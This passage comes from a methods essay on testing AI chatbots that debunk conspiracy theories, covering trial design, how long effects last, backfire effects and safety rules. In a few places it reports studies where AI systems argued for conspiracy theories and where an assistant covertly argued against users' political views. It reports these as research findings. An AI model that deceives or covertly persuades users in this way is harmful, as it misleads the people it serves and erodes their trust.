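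Developers should settle the following before the trial and publish it with the results:

- the exact version of every model, including any that screen participants or score their answers
- the full text of every prompt, and of the instructions participants see
- settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies, and any access to web search
- the number and length of the replies, and what happens when the connection fails
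- any changes made during the trial, with their dates

*Just the Facts* meets much of this standard. It gives dated model versions, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. A name like "GPT-4" would not have been enough, because a company can release several versions under the same name. The paper also prints the prompts word for word and reports that the team changed two sentences of one prompt between recruitment waves.

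Small changes in wording can have large effects. Costello and colleagues found that a model told to promote a conspiracy theory was much less persuasive when it was also told to give only accurate information. The instructions to participants may matter too. In the debunking trials, participants usually read that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. The public DebunkBot site, as Dollman describes it, invited visitors to "Test your beliefs against an AI" and asked whether they would change their minds. He thought this made it sound like a contest that visitors would win by keeping their beliefs.

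Even when researchers fix everything they can, no two users have the same conversation. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that researchers wrongly treat the model as a uniform stimulus, as if everyone had read the same pamphlet. It contrasts language models with an earlier game about fake news, in which a fixed decision tree limited what players could see. With a language model, researchers write a short prompt and have no direct control over what follows.

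A randomised trial can show that the system caused a change even if the system responds differently to each person. Counsellors also adapt to each client, and a trial can still measure the average effect of seeing one. But the average can't show what happened in the conversations that failed, so Wardle and colleagues also want researchers to study transcripts. In the DebunkBot transcripts, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One complained that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Better facts might not persuade these participants if their objection is that the AI believes whatever governments publish.

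Developers should keep every transcript and let outside researchers code a random sample, since a few hand-picked conversations could make any chatbot look good. Publishing every transcript is harder to justify because people may reveal private details. Giving independent researchers supervised access would allow most of the same checks.

### Whether the result applies to the next model

A trial tests one configuration of a system, and the developer may replace the model before the results are published. The evidence that facts drive the effect gives some reason to expect that a newer model supplying equally good facts would also lower belief, and the debunking dialogue worked with both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But a new model may follow the same instructions differently. When Costello and colleagues asked several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories, most did so effectively, while GPT-5.2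 almost entirely refused. Refusal was welcome in that case, but a future model could also refuse to discuss a sensitive theory that its predecessor debunked well.

Developers can start by giving the old and new models the same opening messages and comparing their refusals, factual claims and errors. This takes little effort and may reveal an obvious fault, but it can't measure the effect on people. To measure that, they could randomly assign users to the old or new model. If ratings vary as much as before, the trial would need about 840 people per model to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A busy service could recruit that many quickly, but a small research team might struggle.

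### When a field trial is needed

A field trial tests a system on its intended users in the setting where they would normally encounter it. Researchers can establish efficacy without one, but an operator needs one before claiming a public benefit if the system's users will differ from the efficacy trial's participants in ways that could change the result, or if the system will reach them differently. A bot that replies to strangers on social media meets both conditions.

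On the public DebunkBot site, the model classified 44% of visitors who wrote more than a few words as not having described a conspiracy theory, and two-thirds of those continued to the debunking conversation anyway, according to Dollman. The most common pattern of ratings, from 9% of users, was complete certainty before and after the conversation. Some of these users may have been committed believers, and others may have been joking or testing the bot. A paid study would screen out many such people, but a public service has to deal with them.

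The site could have run a field trial by randomly giving some consenting visitors a written rebuttal or an unrelated chat instead of the debunking dialogue. This would show what the dialogue adds for people who visit, but not whether offering the site to the public helps. To learn that, an operator has to randomise who is offered the site and include everyone who received the offer in the analysis, even those who ignored it.

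Randomising the offer takes many more people than a trial of users. Suppose a chatbot lowers belief by 10 points among those who use it, but only one in ten invited people do. The average effect across everyone invited is then 1 point. With a standard deviation of 22, a trial of users would need about 76 people in each group, and a trial of the invitation about 7,600. The operator also has to get final ratings from people who never opened the chatbot, unless it can measure the outcome from existing records.

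Sehgal and colleagues describe a trial in Chinese schools that gave parents two weeks of access to an HPV vaccine chatbot, to use when they wished. The researchers assigned whole groups instead of individual parents, which reduces the chance that parents will share the chatbot with the control group. Parents with access were substantially more likely to book or obtain a vaccination for their child. Since the control group received no intervention, the trial can't show that the chatbot was better than a leaflet, but it does provide evidence of how parents behave when they use the chatbot under close to ordinary conditions.

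Field trials can be expensive, and requiring one could delay a useful service. Operators can reduce the delay by making the trial part of the launch. For example, a health service that can install a chatbot in only 50 of its 100 clinics this year could choose the 50 by lottery and give the others its best leaflet until they get the chatbot.

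## What should be measured, and for how long?

Most trials of debunking dialogues judge success only by the change in how strongly participants believe their own theory. Participants can rate their belief quickly, and the rating concerns something they actually believe. But if someone's rating for a theory about 9/11 falls from 80 to 65, they may have learned something about steel, become more doubtful about everything they read, or only accepted that one of their arguments was weak. The rating can't distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the person will act differently or what they will think in six months.

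### Whether people concede more than a detail

In *Just the Facts*, the effect was no smaller when the rated sentence left out the person's own evidence, which suggests that people were conceding more than a detail. Belief can also be measured with wording that neither the participant nor the AI wrote. In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues identified 303 people whose theory closely matched an item on the standard list of 15. The dialogue lowered belief in that item by 12.0 points relative to the control arm. In the ADL-supported trial, the effect was 11.7 points with ready-made wording and 13.1 with the participant's own wording.

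Researchers can also measure beliefs about the wider event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covers the Charlie Kirk experiment and an earlier one, run in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Both measured belief in the participant's own theory, in a possible cover-up and in hidden factors behind the event, as well as trust in the official explanation. After the Trump shooting, the dialogue lowered the three beliefs by 7 to 8 points relative to an unrelated chat, but it had no clear effect on trust in the official explanation, which hardly existed yet. After Kirk's death, when more was known, trust rose by 5.1 points. A person can reasonably give up one explanation before accepting another, so it helps to measure belief in the conspiracy theory and trust in the official explanation separately.

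### Why lower belief is not the same as accuracy

A fall in belief is an improvement only if the belief is false. Researchers can measure accuracy with the squared error:

(*p* − *t*)²

Here *p* is the person's credence, or how likely they think the claim is to be true, from 0 to 1, and *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. A lower score is better. If someone's credence in a false claim falls from 0.8 to 0.6, their score improves from 0.64 to 0.36. If the claim is true, the same fall worsens their score from 0.04 to 0.16. If a trial recorded only the change in belief, both falls would count as equal successes.

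Squaring the error encourages honest answers. If a person thinks a claim has probability *q* of being true and answers *p*, their expected score is *q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If researchers used the plain distance between *p* and *t* instead, someone who thought a claim 60% likely would get the best expected score by claiming to be certain of it.

The score is most useful when participants rate a mixture of true and false claims. A participant might begin with a credence of 0.8 in each of five true claims and 0.4 in each of five false ones, for an average score of 0.10. Suppose a chatbot then makes them more suspicious of everything, and each credence drops by 0.2. Their belief in the false claims halves, but their average score stays at 0.10 because they lose as much accuracy on the true claims as they gain on the false ones. Researchers should calculate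 the score for each person before averaging, since large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average credence.

Some trials already collect part of the necessary data. The 2024 study's questionnaire included three real conspiracies alongside the 15 false ones, and the antisemitism trial's included five real ones. Real conspiracies are a good test of whether a system has taught people to reject anything that sounds like a plot. Questionnaires should also include ordinary facts that a careless debunker might undermine. For example, a vaccine chatbot should lower belief that the HPV vaccine causes infertility without persuading parents that the vaccine has no side effects.

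Asking everyone about the same true claims gives a far more precise answer than relying on the few participants who happen to name a real conspiracy. But somebody has to decide which claims are true, and the score doesn't work for claims that nobody can settle yet.

### Whether people reason better

A person can give up a false belief without getting better at spotting the next one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) tested this over a month with 67 people, using a chatbot whose instructions were adapted from the 2024 DebunkBot study. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with the chatbot, and then judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by 21% on average during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

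This result is worrying but far from conclusive. Each unassisted test had only four new items per person, and the items differed from one phase to the next, so the later items may have been harder. No group practised without the chatbot, so it is hard to rule out boredom or fatigue. Still, the study was right to test people on new claims after taking the AI away.

The 2024 study also offers a little evidence on reasoning. About 12 days after the conversation, 623 participants answered questions about how willing they were to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. Costello and colleagues later found almost no difference between the debunking and control groups (*d* = 0.04). The dialogue had changed what people thought about a theory, but apparently not how open-minded they considered themselves.

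*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a chatbot designed to encourage reflection moderately increased people's intellectual humility, their readiness to accept that they could be wrong. The increase was just as large 14 days later. But humility is only part of good reasoning, and someone who becomes less sure of everything may not have learned to tell a good source from a bad one.

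Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments in which people's sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Whether people act differently

Studies need to measure behaviour separately from attitudes because the conversations that change attitudes most may not change behaviour most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

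The team compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment (0.05) and weak in the second (0.18), but with so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Still, the approach that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the least effective at producing signatures, although it raised signing by 16.2 points.

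The two effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A vaccine chatbot could similarly raise vaccination by prompting willing parents to book an appointment, without reassuring hesitant ones. That would benefit public health, but it would not show that the chatbot changes beliefs. A trial should therefore measure both beliefs and behavior, and report them separately for people who were willing and unwilling at the start.

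### Whether trust is deserved

More trust in institutions or AI is not always an improvement. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in AI before and after an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Trust rose in both groups, and in the first experiment it rose more when the AI argued for the theory (by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale) than when it argued against it (0.37). A developer who measured only trust would have preferred the version that promoted conspiracy theories. It would be better to show participants a mixture of correct and incorrect AI answers and count how often they accept each kind.

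A question about trust can also miss users' dissatisfaction. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income. Users trusted it about as much as the ordinary version and sent it about as many messages, but were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

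### A fuller set of outcomes

Wardle and colleagues argue that research on AI persuasion concentrates too much on short-term changes in attitude. They want it to cover behaviour, lasting changes in belief and how people look for information. The table lists a practical way to measure each main outcome.

| Outcome | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Squared error on a mixed set of true and false claims | Someone must decide which claims are true |
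| General conspiracy thinking | Ratings of theories that the conversation did not cover | A lower score may also reflect disbelief in real conspiracies |
| Checking of sources | A new claim and a web browser, with a record of what the person opens | People may check more carefully when they know researchers are watching |
| Sharing | Real posts that the person can choose to share, or, with permission, their account activity | Many people rarely share anything |
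| Health behaviour | Appointment and vaccination records | Records can take months to show a difference |
| Trust in institutions | Questions about specific bodies and explanations | Some distrust is justified |
| Trust in AI | How often the person accepts correct and incorrect AI answers | The test must include deliberate errors, which researchers then have to correct |
| Distress | A short, established questionnaire before the conversation, after it and at follow-up | An average can hide a few people who are much worse off |

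A trial doesn't need to treat all of these outcomes as equally important. If it tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even when the system has no effect. Developers should therefore preregister one main outcome that matches what they intend to claim, such as vaccinations for a chatbot meant to increase vaccination, or how well pupils judge new claims without the chatbot's help for one meant to teach critical thinking in classrooms.

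### How long the effects have lasted

Other trials have found much more decay than the 2024 study did. In the table, the share of people who returned is the number analysed at follow-up divided by the number in the original analysis.

| Trial | Subject | Time since the conversation | People who returned | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Views of social media | 3 weeks | 86% | 60% |
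| ADL-supported trial | Antisemitic theories | 5–6 weeks | 73% | 49% |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 study | Various conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 86% | No significant decline |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | British policy issues | 5–10 months | 69% | 14% |

The effect on political attitudes also faded in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with between 36% and 42% remaining after one month. In the HPV trial, neither chatbot had a detectable effect after 45 days. The 2024 result therefore looks unusually durable. People may hold on to a changed view of the moon landings more easily than a changed view of a policy they keep hearing about, but only about half of the effect lasted in the antisemitism trial, which used much the same procedure as the 2024 study. An operator should not assume that a new system will match the best result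 in the field.

The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is the only one in the table that runs beyond two months. They contacted people a median of ten months after the conversation and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The team also ran a fundraising experiment, in which an AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the AI's effect on their donations was no longer detectable.

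These experiments were about policies and charity, so they don't show what happens to conspiracy beliefs after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues say that earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion lasted one and two months, which suggests that nobody has yet tracked people after a debunking dialogue for longer than the 2024 study did.

One early follow-up is not enough to predict how much of an effect will last. If about 40% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments with different AI models, but it suggests that effects fade quickly at first and more slowly later. Three measurements, perhaps after a week, two months and six months or more, would show this pattern much better than one.

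The advantage over simpler materials can fade too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue about a misconception with textbook reading and an unrelated AI chat. After ten days, the dialogue group believed the misconception less than the textbook group did. By two months, that gap had narrowed. Belief was 20 points lower in the dialogue group and 12 points lower in the textbook group than in the unrelated-chat group. Both methods still seemed to help, but a school choosing between them would care most about the eight-point difference.

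### Two ways to calculate what remains

The most direct way to measure durability is to compare the randomly assigned groups again at follow-up. The antisemitism trial's figure of 49% comes instead from what the researchers call a persistence analysis, which estimates how well each person's immediate change in belief predicts their change at follow-up. A result of 1 would mean that the whole change lasted, and 0 would mean that none of it did.

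This method gives more precise estimates because it accounts for people whose beliefs never changed. But its comparisons no longer reflect only the differences created by random assignment. Suppose a participant misread the statement the first time, noticed the mistake and gave a lower rating at both later points. The analysis would count that as a lasting change, although the AI did not cause it.

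The two methods can also lead to different conclusions. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a new event, a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan. When they compared the randomised groups directly, they found no effect of the earlier dialogue on conspiracy beliefs about the attack. In the persistence analysis, 12% of people's change in belief about Kirk's death carried over to their beliefs about the attack. The researchers rightly call this second result only suggestive. A developer should use the direct comparison as the main test and report the persistence analysis alongside it.

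### People who do not come back

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* analysed only people who had completed all four ratings, which could have biased its results.

Suppose a debunking dialogue initially lowers belief by 16 points relative to the control arm. Six months later, 70% of each group returns, and the difference among them is 10 points, or 63% of the original effect. The average effect across all participants depends on what happened to the missing 30%. If researchers count them as unchanged since before the conversation, the average is (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7 points, or 44% of the original. If the missing people kept the full 16-point effect, the average is 11.8 points. If the dialogue left them 5 points more convinced than similar people in the control arm, it is 5.5 points. A report should give this range of 5.5 to 11.8 points as well as the 10-point difference among those who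 returned.

Counting missing people as unchanged is usually cautious, but not always. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and everyone's belief in the trial drifts down by 5 points. If 10% of the chatbot group and 50% of the control group go missing, this method gives average falls of 4.5 and 2.5 points, so the chatbot appears to have a 2-point effect.

One alternative, Lee bounds, corrects for uneven dropout by removing people from the analysis in the group that kept more of its members, until both groups have kept the same share. Researchers do this twice, first removing the people with the highest final ratings and then those with the lowest, to get a range for the effect. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left during or after the debunking dialogue, three left the unrelated chat and nobody left the group that read a list of facts. With this correction, the dialogue still had an effect on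 people's own theories compared with the unrelated chat. Its advantage over the list of facts was less certain, because the confidence intervals around the range included zero.

Researchers can also give more weight to returning participants who resemble the missing ones. In the Kirk follow-up, people who had received the debunking dialogue scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs than the other groups, a barely significant difference. Weighting reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which was no longer significant. Weighting can correct for differences researchers measured, such as age or initial belief, but not for unmeasured ones, such as distrust of the university running the study.

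Good follow-up is better than any of these corrections. Short questionnaires, fair payment and several reminders should help, and researchers should report how many people returned in each group at each follow-up. For example, the original manuscript of the 2024 study reports that 14% did not complete the follow-up, but the later analysis of open-mindedness reports that about 78% completed the first follow-up. These figures may refer to different questionnaires, and readers need to know which figure applies to which result.

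### What people hear afterwards

In *Just the Facts*, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to controls even among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to share the theory. But these participants gave their second rating before they could talk to those friends and relatives.

A later conversation can undo the effect of an earlier one. Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, then followed up with a conversation that revealed the deception and corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the misleading AI raised belief by 13.7 points, and after the correction belief was about 6 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about correction, but it should make developers cautious about assuming that debunking lasts. Someone who talks to DebunkBot and then to a persuasive chatbot that supports the theory might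 change their mind back. The experiments did not test that order, and an ordinary counterargument would not have the added force of revealing that the first AI had lied.

To test whether a change in belief lasts when challenged, researchers could wait a month after the dialogue, then show a randomly chosen group of participants a typical video supporting their theory and measure their belief before and after it. A control group that had never received the dialogue would need to watch the same video. Comparing the two groups would show whether the dialogue had given people arguments they could still use. Researchers would need participants' consent and would have to correct the video's false claims afterwards.

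News events provide a less artificial test of whether debunking protects people against future theories. Two months after the first Trump experiment, police found another gunman near Trump. Participants who had received the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the new attempt. The Kirk dialogue had no such effect on beliefs about the Michigan attack in the main analysis. One positive and one null result are not enough to support the claim that debunking offers this protection.

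### Whether repeat conversations help

If an effect fades, a second conversation might restore it. Hackenburg and colleagues call for trials of whether repeated conversations sustain or add to an effect. The closest large test, by Velez and colleagues, gives little reason to expect that they do. Its assistant could raise its arguments repeatedly over eight weeks, yet it changed attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. Users whose earlier chats had suggested more chances to raise the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

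Those arguments were brief asides in conversations about something else, and 40% of users never saw one. We can therefore learn little from them about a full debunking dialogue that a person agrees to repeat. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of people discussing the same topic with an AI over four weeks, criticises treating attitude change as a single endpoint. Such data can show whether belief falls further with each conversation, levels off or rebounds in between.

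A proper trial of boosters would randomly assign people who had completed one dialogue to another dialogue a month later, a written summary of the first one, or nothing. If researchers measured belief a week after the booster, they would be comparing a week-old conversation with a five-week-old one, and the booster would look good even if its effect soon vanished. They should measure every group again at least two or three months after the last booster, including people who were offered a booster but did not take it. They should also test how well participants judge new claims without the AI, because Rani and colleagues' result raises the possibility that frequent help makes people worse at this.

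### How long each use needs

The length of follow-up should depend on how long the change in belief needs to last. A vaccine chatbot, for example, only needs to influence parents until the appointment. Researchers should follow vaccination records until the dose is due, with some extra time for late appointments, and longer if the child needs a second dose.

A campaign chatbot's effect needs to last until polling day, which could be three days away for a late text message and several months away for an early one. Reducing belief in election fraud is harder, because the claims are likely to return with the next election. Developers who say their system reduces this belief should measure it again at that election.

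For theories about breaking news, the first few days matter most because many people form an opinion then. Follow-ups after a week and a month would show whether the effect outlasts the initial public attention. Researchers should also recalculate the accuracy score if new facts emerge, since a claim that looked false in the first week may turn out true.

There is no natural deadline for measuring belief in long-established conspiracy theories. Developers who want to claim a lasting change should follow people for at least six months, and preferably a year, because changes in political attitudes faded considerably over ten months. Those with only a two-month follow-up can still say that the effect lasted two months. Schools should test pupils on new claims, without the chatbot, several months after the lessons.

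Systems for violent extremists need the longest follow-up, because people have to stay away from violence for years.

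## How can a trial find the people who are left worse off?

Even a long follow-up can miss harm if researchers report only averages. A debunking dialogue might lower a group's average belief while making some people more convinced. Psychologists call this backfire, and they have argued for more than fifteen years about how often it happens.

### The backfire debate

The best-known evidence comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), in which students read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some with a correction. In one experiment, the claim was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded. Conservatives who read the correction believed the claim more than conservatives who didn't. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their view than they started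 with.

Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, says that only two of the five studies in the series produced a backfire effect. He complains that others took the results to mean that all corrections are counterproductive, and says later research suggests backfire is "extremely rare in practice".

Wood and Porter (2019) ran the largest study that failed to find a backfire effect. According to *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020), they tested 52 corrections in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and none backfired, even though they chose political issues on which backfire seemed especially likely.

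The same review suggests that poor measurement explains many of the earlier cases. About 81% of the reported backfire effects came from studies that measured belief with a single question. A person's answers to one question often vary, so an unusually low first rating tends to be followed by a higher one (regression to the mean). If a correction was given between the two ratings, the rise can be mistaken for a backfire effect.

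Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested this explanation with 21 false claims, such as that Marmite is mostly meat. People rated each claim from 0 to 10, and some then read a correction. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of people who had read a correction raised their rating of a claim by at least two points, compared with 24.0% of those who had not. In the second experiment, which assigned people to the groups at random, the figures were about 14% and 25%, although one sentence in the paper appears to swap the two groups. Rises after a correction were most common for the claims that people rated least consistently, and were no more common for the claims they considered important.

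Another theory is that corrections can backfire because repeating the false claim makes it more familiar. That would be a problem for a chatbot that begins by restating the user's claim. But *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* found only one clear demonstration, in an unpublished manuscript about a flu vaccine flyer. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* later repeated a different vaccine experiment with more reliable measures and did not find the effect.

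*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the American Psychological Association's current position, calls backfire "fairly rare" and says corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them. Researchers now disagree more about how much corrections help than about whether they backfire. One meta-analysis found that correcting false claims about science had no significant average benefit (*d* = 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26). *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objects that the meta-analysis wrongly pooled two different kinds of effect, while *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends the method. Even if the disputed estimate is right, corrections are unlikely to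 backfire much on average.

However, these studies mostly tested whether a group's average belief rose. Nyhan and Reifler, for example, looked for a rise among conservatives or liberals as a whole. A trial could find no such rise in any group even if the correction had made some individuals more certain. The participants were also mostly students and ordinary survey-takers, so the results are less reassuring about committed believers.

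### How a good average can hide harm

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot. Eighty lower their belief by 20 points, and the other twenty raise it by 5. The average change is a fall of (80 × 20 − 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 15 points. A chatbot that lowered everyone's belief by 15 points would produce the same average.

Some ways of presenting debunking trials make rises in belief hard to see. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues compare the comments of 584 people whose belief fell with those of 474 people whose belief stayed the same or rose. That grouping makes sense for studying why people were unpersuaded, but a safety analysis has to separate the people whose belief rose from those whose belief stayed the same. The paper's plots of individual changes also stop at a rise of 25 points and a fall of 45, which leaves out 122 people in the first experiment and 78 in the second. Most of them probably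 had falls of more than 45 points, since people who start at around 80 have little room to rise.

That lack of room can hide harm too. Someone who starts at 100 cannot give a higher rating, however much more committed they become.

Other researchers can now check for themselves whose ratings rose, because the corrected data for the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues include each participant's ratings before and after the conversation and the arm they were in. Plotting every change in the two arms side by side would take an afternoon.

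### Why one trial cannot identify who backfired

Suppose a woman's belief rating rises from 70 to 80 after a debunking dialogue. The chatbot may have annoyed her into becoming more convinced, or her first answer may have been hasty and she would have moved to 80 even after an unrelated chat about firefighters. Nobody can tell which, because she had only one of the two conversations. Giving her the other one later would not resolve this, because the first might still be affecting her.

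A control arm does allow researchers to estimate how many people must have been affected. Imagine that 12% of people in the debunking arm raise their belief by at least 10 points, and 8% of controls do the same. For simplicity, call a person harmed if they would rise by that much after the debunking dialogue but not after the unrelated chat. Call them protected if the reverse is true. Then:

*H* = *T* − *C* + *P*

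Here *H* is the share harmed, *T* and *C* are the shares who rise in the debunking and control arms, and *P* is the share protected. People who would rise after either conversation count in both *T* and *C*, so they cancel out. *H* is at least 12 − 8 = 4%, because *P* cannot be negative, and at most 12%, because everyone harmed would rise after the debunking conversation.

The table shows how the same trial result could come from either extreme.

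| Out of every 100 people | Fewest possible harmed | Most possible harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Would rise after either conversation | 8 | 0 |
| Would rise only after debunking (harmed) | 4 | 12 |
| Would rise only after the unrelated chat (protected) | 0 | 8 |
| Would rise after neither | 88 | 80 |

If a million people like those in the trial used the system, it would harm between 40,000 and 120,000 of them, but the trial could not show which ones. With 500 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the four-point excess runs from about 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the minimum of 40,000 could be as low as 3,000 or as high as 77,000.

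The same reasoning shows that a reassuring result doesn't rule out harm. In the second experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, belief in the claim rose for fewer people after a correction than without one, so the minimum share harmed is zero. But the comparison alone can't rule out that the corrections harmed up to 14% of people on a typical claim. The link between these rises and inconsistent ratings suggests that most of them were noise, which makes a figure near zero much more plausible. The public DebunkBot site had no control arm, so there is no way to calculate a useful minimum for its users.

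Better measurement can narrow the range. Suppose researchers average the answers to several questions about the belief, which removes much of the random variation, and the shares who rise are now 5% and 1% instead of 12% and 8%. The minimum is still 4%, but the maximum is now 5%.

Looking at groups separately can also reveal harm that the overall comparison misses. Imagine that a quarter of participants distrust AI, and that belief in the debunked claim rises in 20% of them after debunking, compared with 8% of similar controls. Among everyone else, the figures are 4% and 8%. Belief then rises in 8% of each arm overall, so the trial seems to show no excess. But the 12-point excess among the distrustful quarter means the system harmed at least 3% of all participants. Researchers would need to preregister such groups.

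Trials large enough to show a benefit are often far too small to find the people who are left worse off. About 45 people in each arm can be enough to detect an average benefit of 13 points. Detecting a difference between 12% and 8% in the share of people whose scores rise takes about 880 in each arm, and detecting a difference between 10% and 8% takes about 3,200.

### What angry transcripts can show

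Brown, Wardle and Scales studied the public transcripts of the 2024 DebunkBot conversations to see how people resisted the chatbot. Wardle and colleagues report that resistance was central to the conversations of the people most invested in their theories. Some unconvinced participants said they had not changed their minds, while others were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Some thought the chatbot was naive, and others argued that liberals had programmed all such systems.

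Wardle and colleagues worry that these conversations may have reinforced people's beliefs, and that a bad experience with one chatbot could make people distrust AI in general. They cite research suggesting that people who notice one deceptive advert may come to see all advertising as deceptive. The concern is reasonable, because someone who decides that every chatbot is politically biased may also reject good medical information from one.

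The transcripts show that these reactions happened and can help a developer find the replies that provoke people, but they can't show that the debunking dialogue strengthened anyone's belief. A person who is angry at the chatbot may have been angry about the subject beforehand, and some people will lose patience even with a chatbot that asks about cats and dogs.

People can also criticise the AI and still be persuaded by it. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 22% of the people whose belief fell by up to 20 points criticised the AI when they explained their answer, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. Criticism may therefore be a sign that the dialogue is working less well, but it is a poor substitute for measuring belief.

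A better study would have coders read transcripts from both arms and record hostility and accusations of bias, without seeing the participants' ratings. The researchers would then compare the arms and check whether hostile participants in the debunking arm were more likely to have raised their belief. They would also need to measure trust in AI both before and after the conversation, whereas *Just the Facts* measured it only before. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that trust rose on average after an AI argued against a conspiracy theory, but it could still have collapsed for a minority.

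### Safety rules for a trial

The first rule should be to publish the full distribution of belief changes for every arm. A simple chart would show how many people's ratings fell by more than 20 points, fell by less, stayed the same, or rose by various amounts. It should show people who left without giving a final rating as a separate group, since those who disliked the conversation most may be among them.

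Researchers should also preregister how large a rise they will count as harm. The threshold should be larger than the ordinary variation in people's answers, which is why Swire-Thompson and colleagues ignored one-point changes on their 0–10 scale. But a rise of 20 points on a 0–100 scale is impossible for anyone who starts above 80, as many participants in debunking trials do. A threshold of 10 points is a reasonable compromise when combined with a second measure that has more room to rise, such as willingness to act on the theory.

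Some harms will not appear in a belief rating. Drug trials record adverse events, meaning anything harmful that happens to a participant during the study, whether or not the drug seems to have caused it. A trial of a belief-change system should do the same for severe distress, threats of violence or self-harm, and decisions to stop a medical treatment. Staff should record these events the same way in every arm, because comparing the arms is the only good way to tell whether the system makes them more common.

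Serious events may still occur in public use even if a trial records none. If none of *n* participants has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,500 participants, that is 0.2%, or 2,000 cases among a million users. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the original DebunkBot studies as minimal risk, according to Costello and colleagues. That seems sensible for a short, supervised conversation with paid adults, but it does not establish the level of risk for a million people using a chatbot alone.

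Researchers should follow up the people who resisted, including anyone whose belief rose or who became hostile. Many of the rises will shrink through regression to the mean, so researchers should also contact people in the control arm whose belief rose. The most useful comparison is how many people in each arm as a whole are still above their starting rating after two months. If the debunking arm no longer has more of them, the rises were probably noise or passing irritation. Interviews with the people who remain more convinced could then help the developer work out what went wrong.

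Finally, the trial needs stopping rules, which state in advance which results would make researchers pause or end it. For example, they might pause if the share of people with a harmful rise is at least 5 points higher in the debunking arm and the difference is statistically significant. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless system has about a 14% chance of failing at least one. A 1% threshold at each check keeps the total risk below 5%, but researchers will take longer to detect real harm. Since pausing a trial does much less damage than continuing to harm people, researchers might reasonably accept more false alarms than they would when testing for a benefit.

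A person should review the conversation immediately after a single credible threat of violence or suicide, without waiting for statistics. Someone outside the development team should decide whether to resume, because the developer has an interest in continuing. An operator can keep similar rules after release by continuing to assign a small share of consenting users to a control conversation.

### Whether small, rare rises should count

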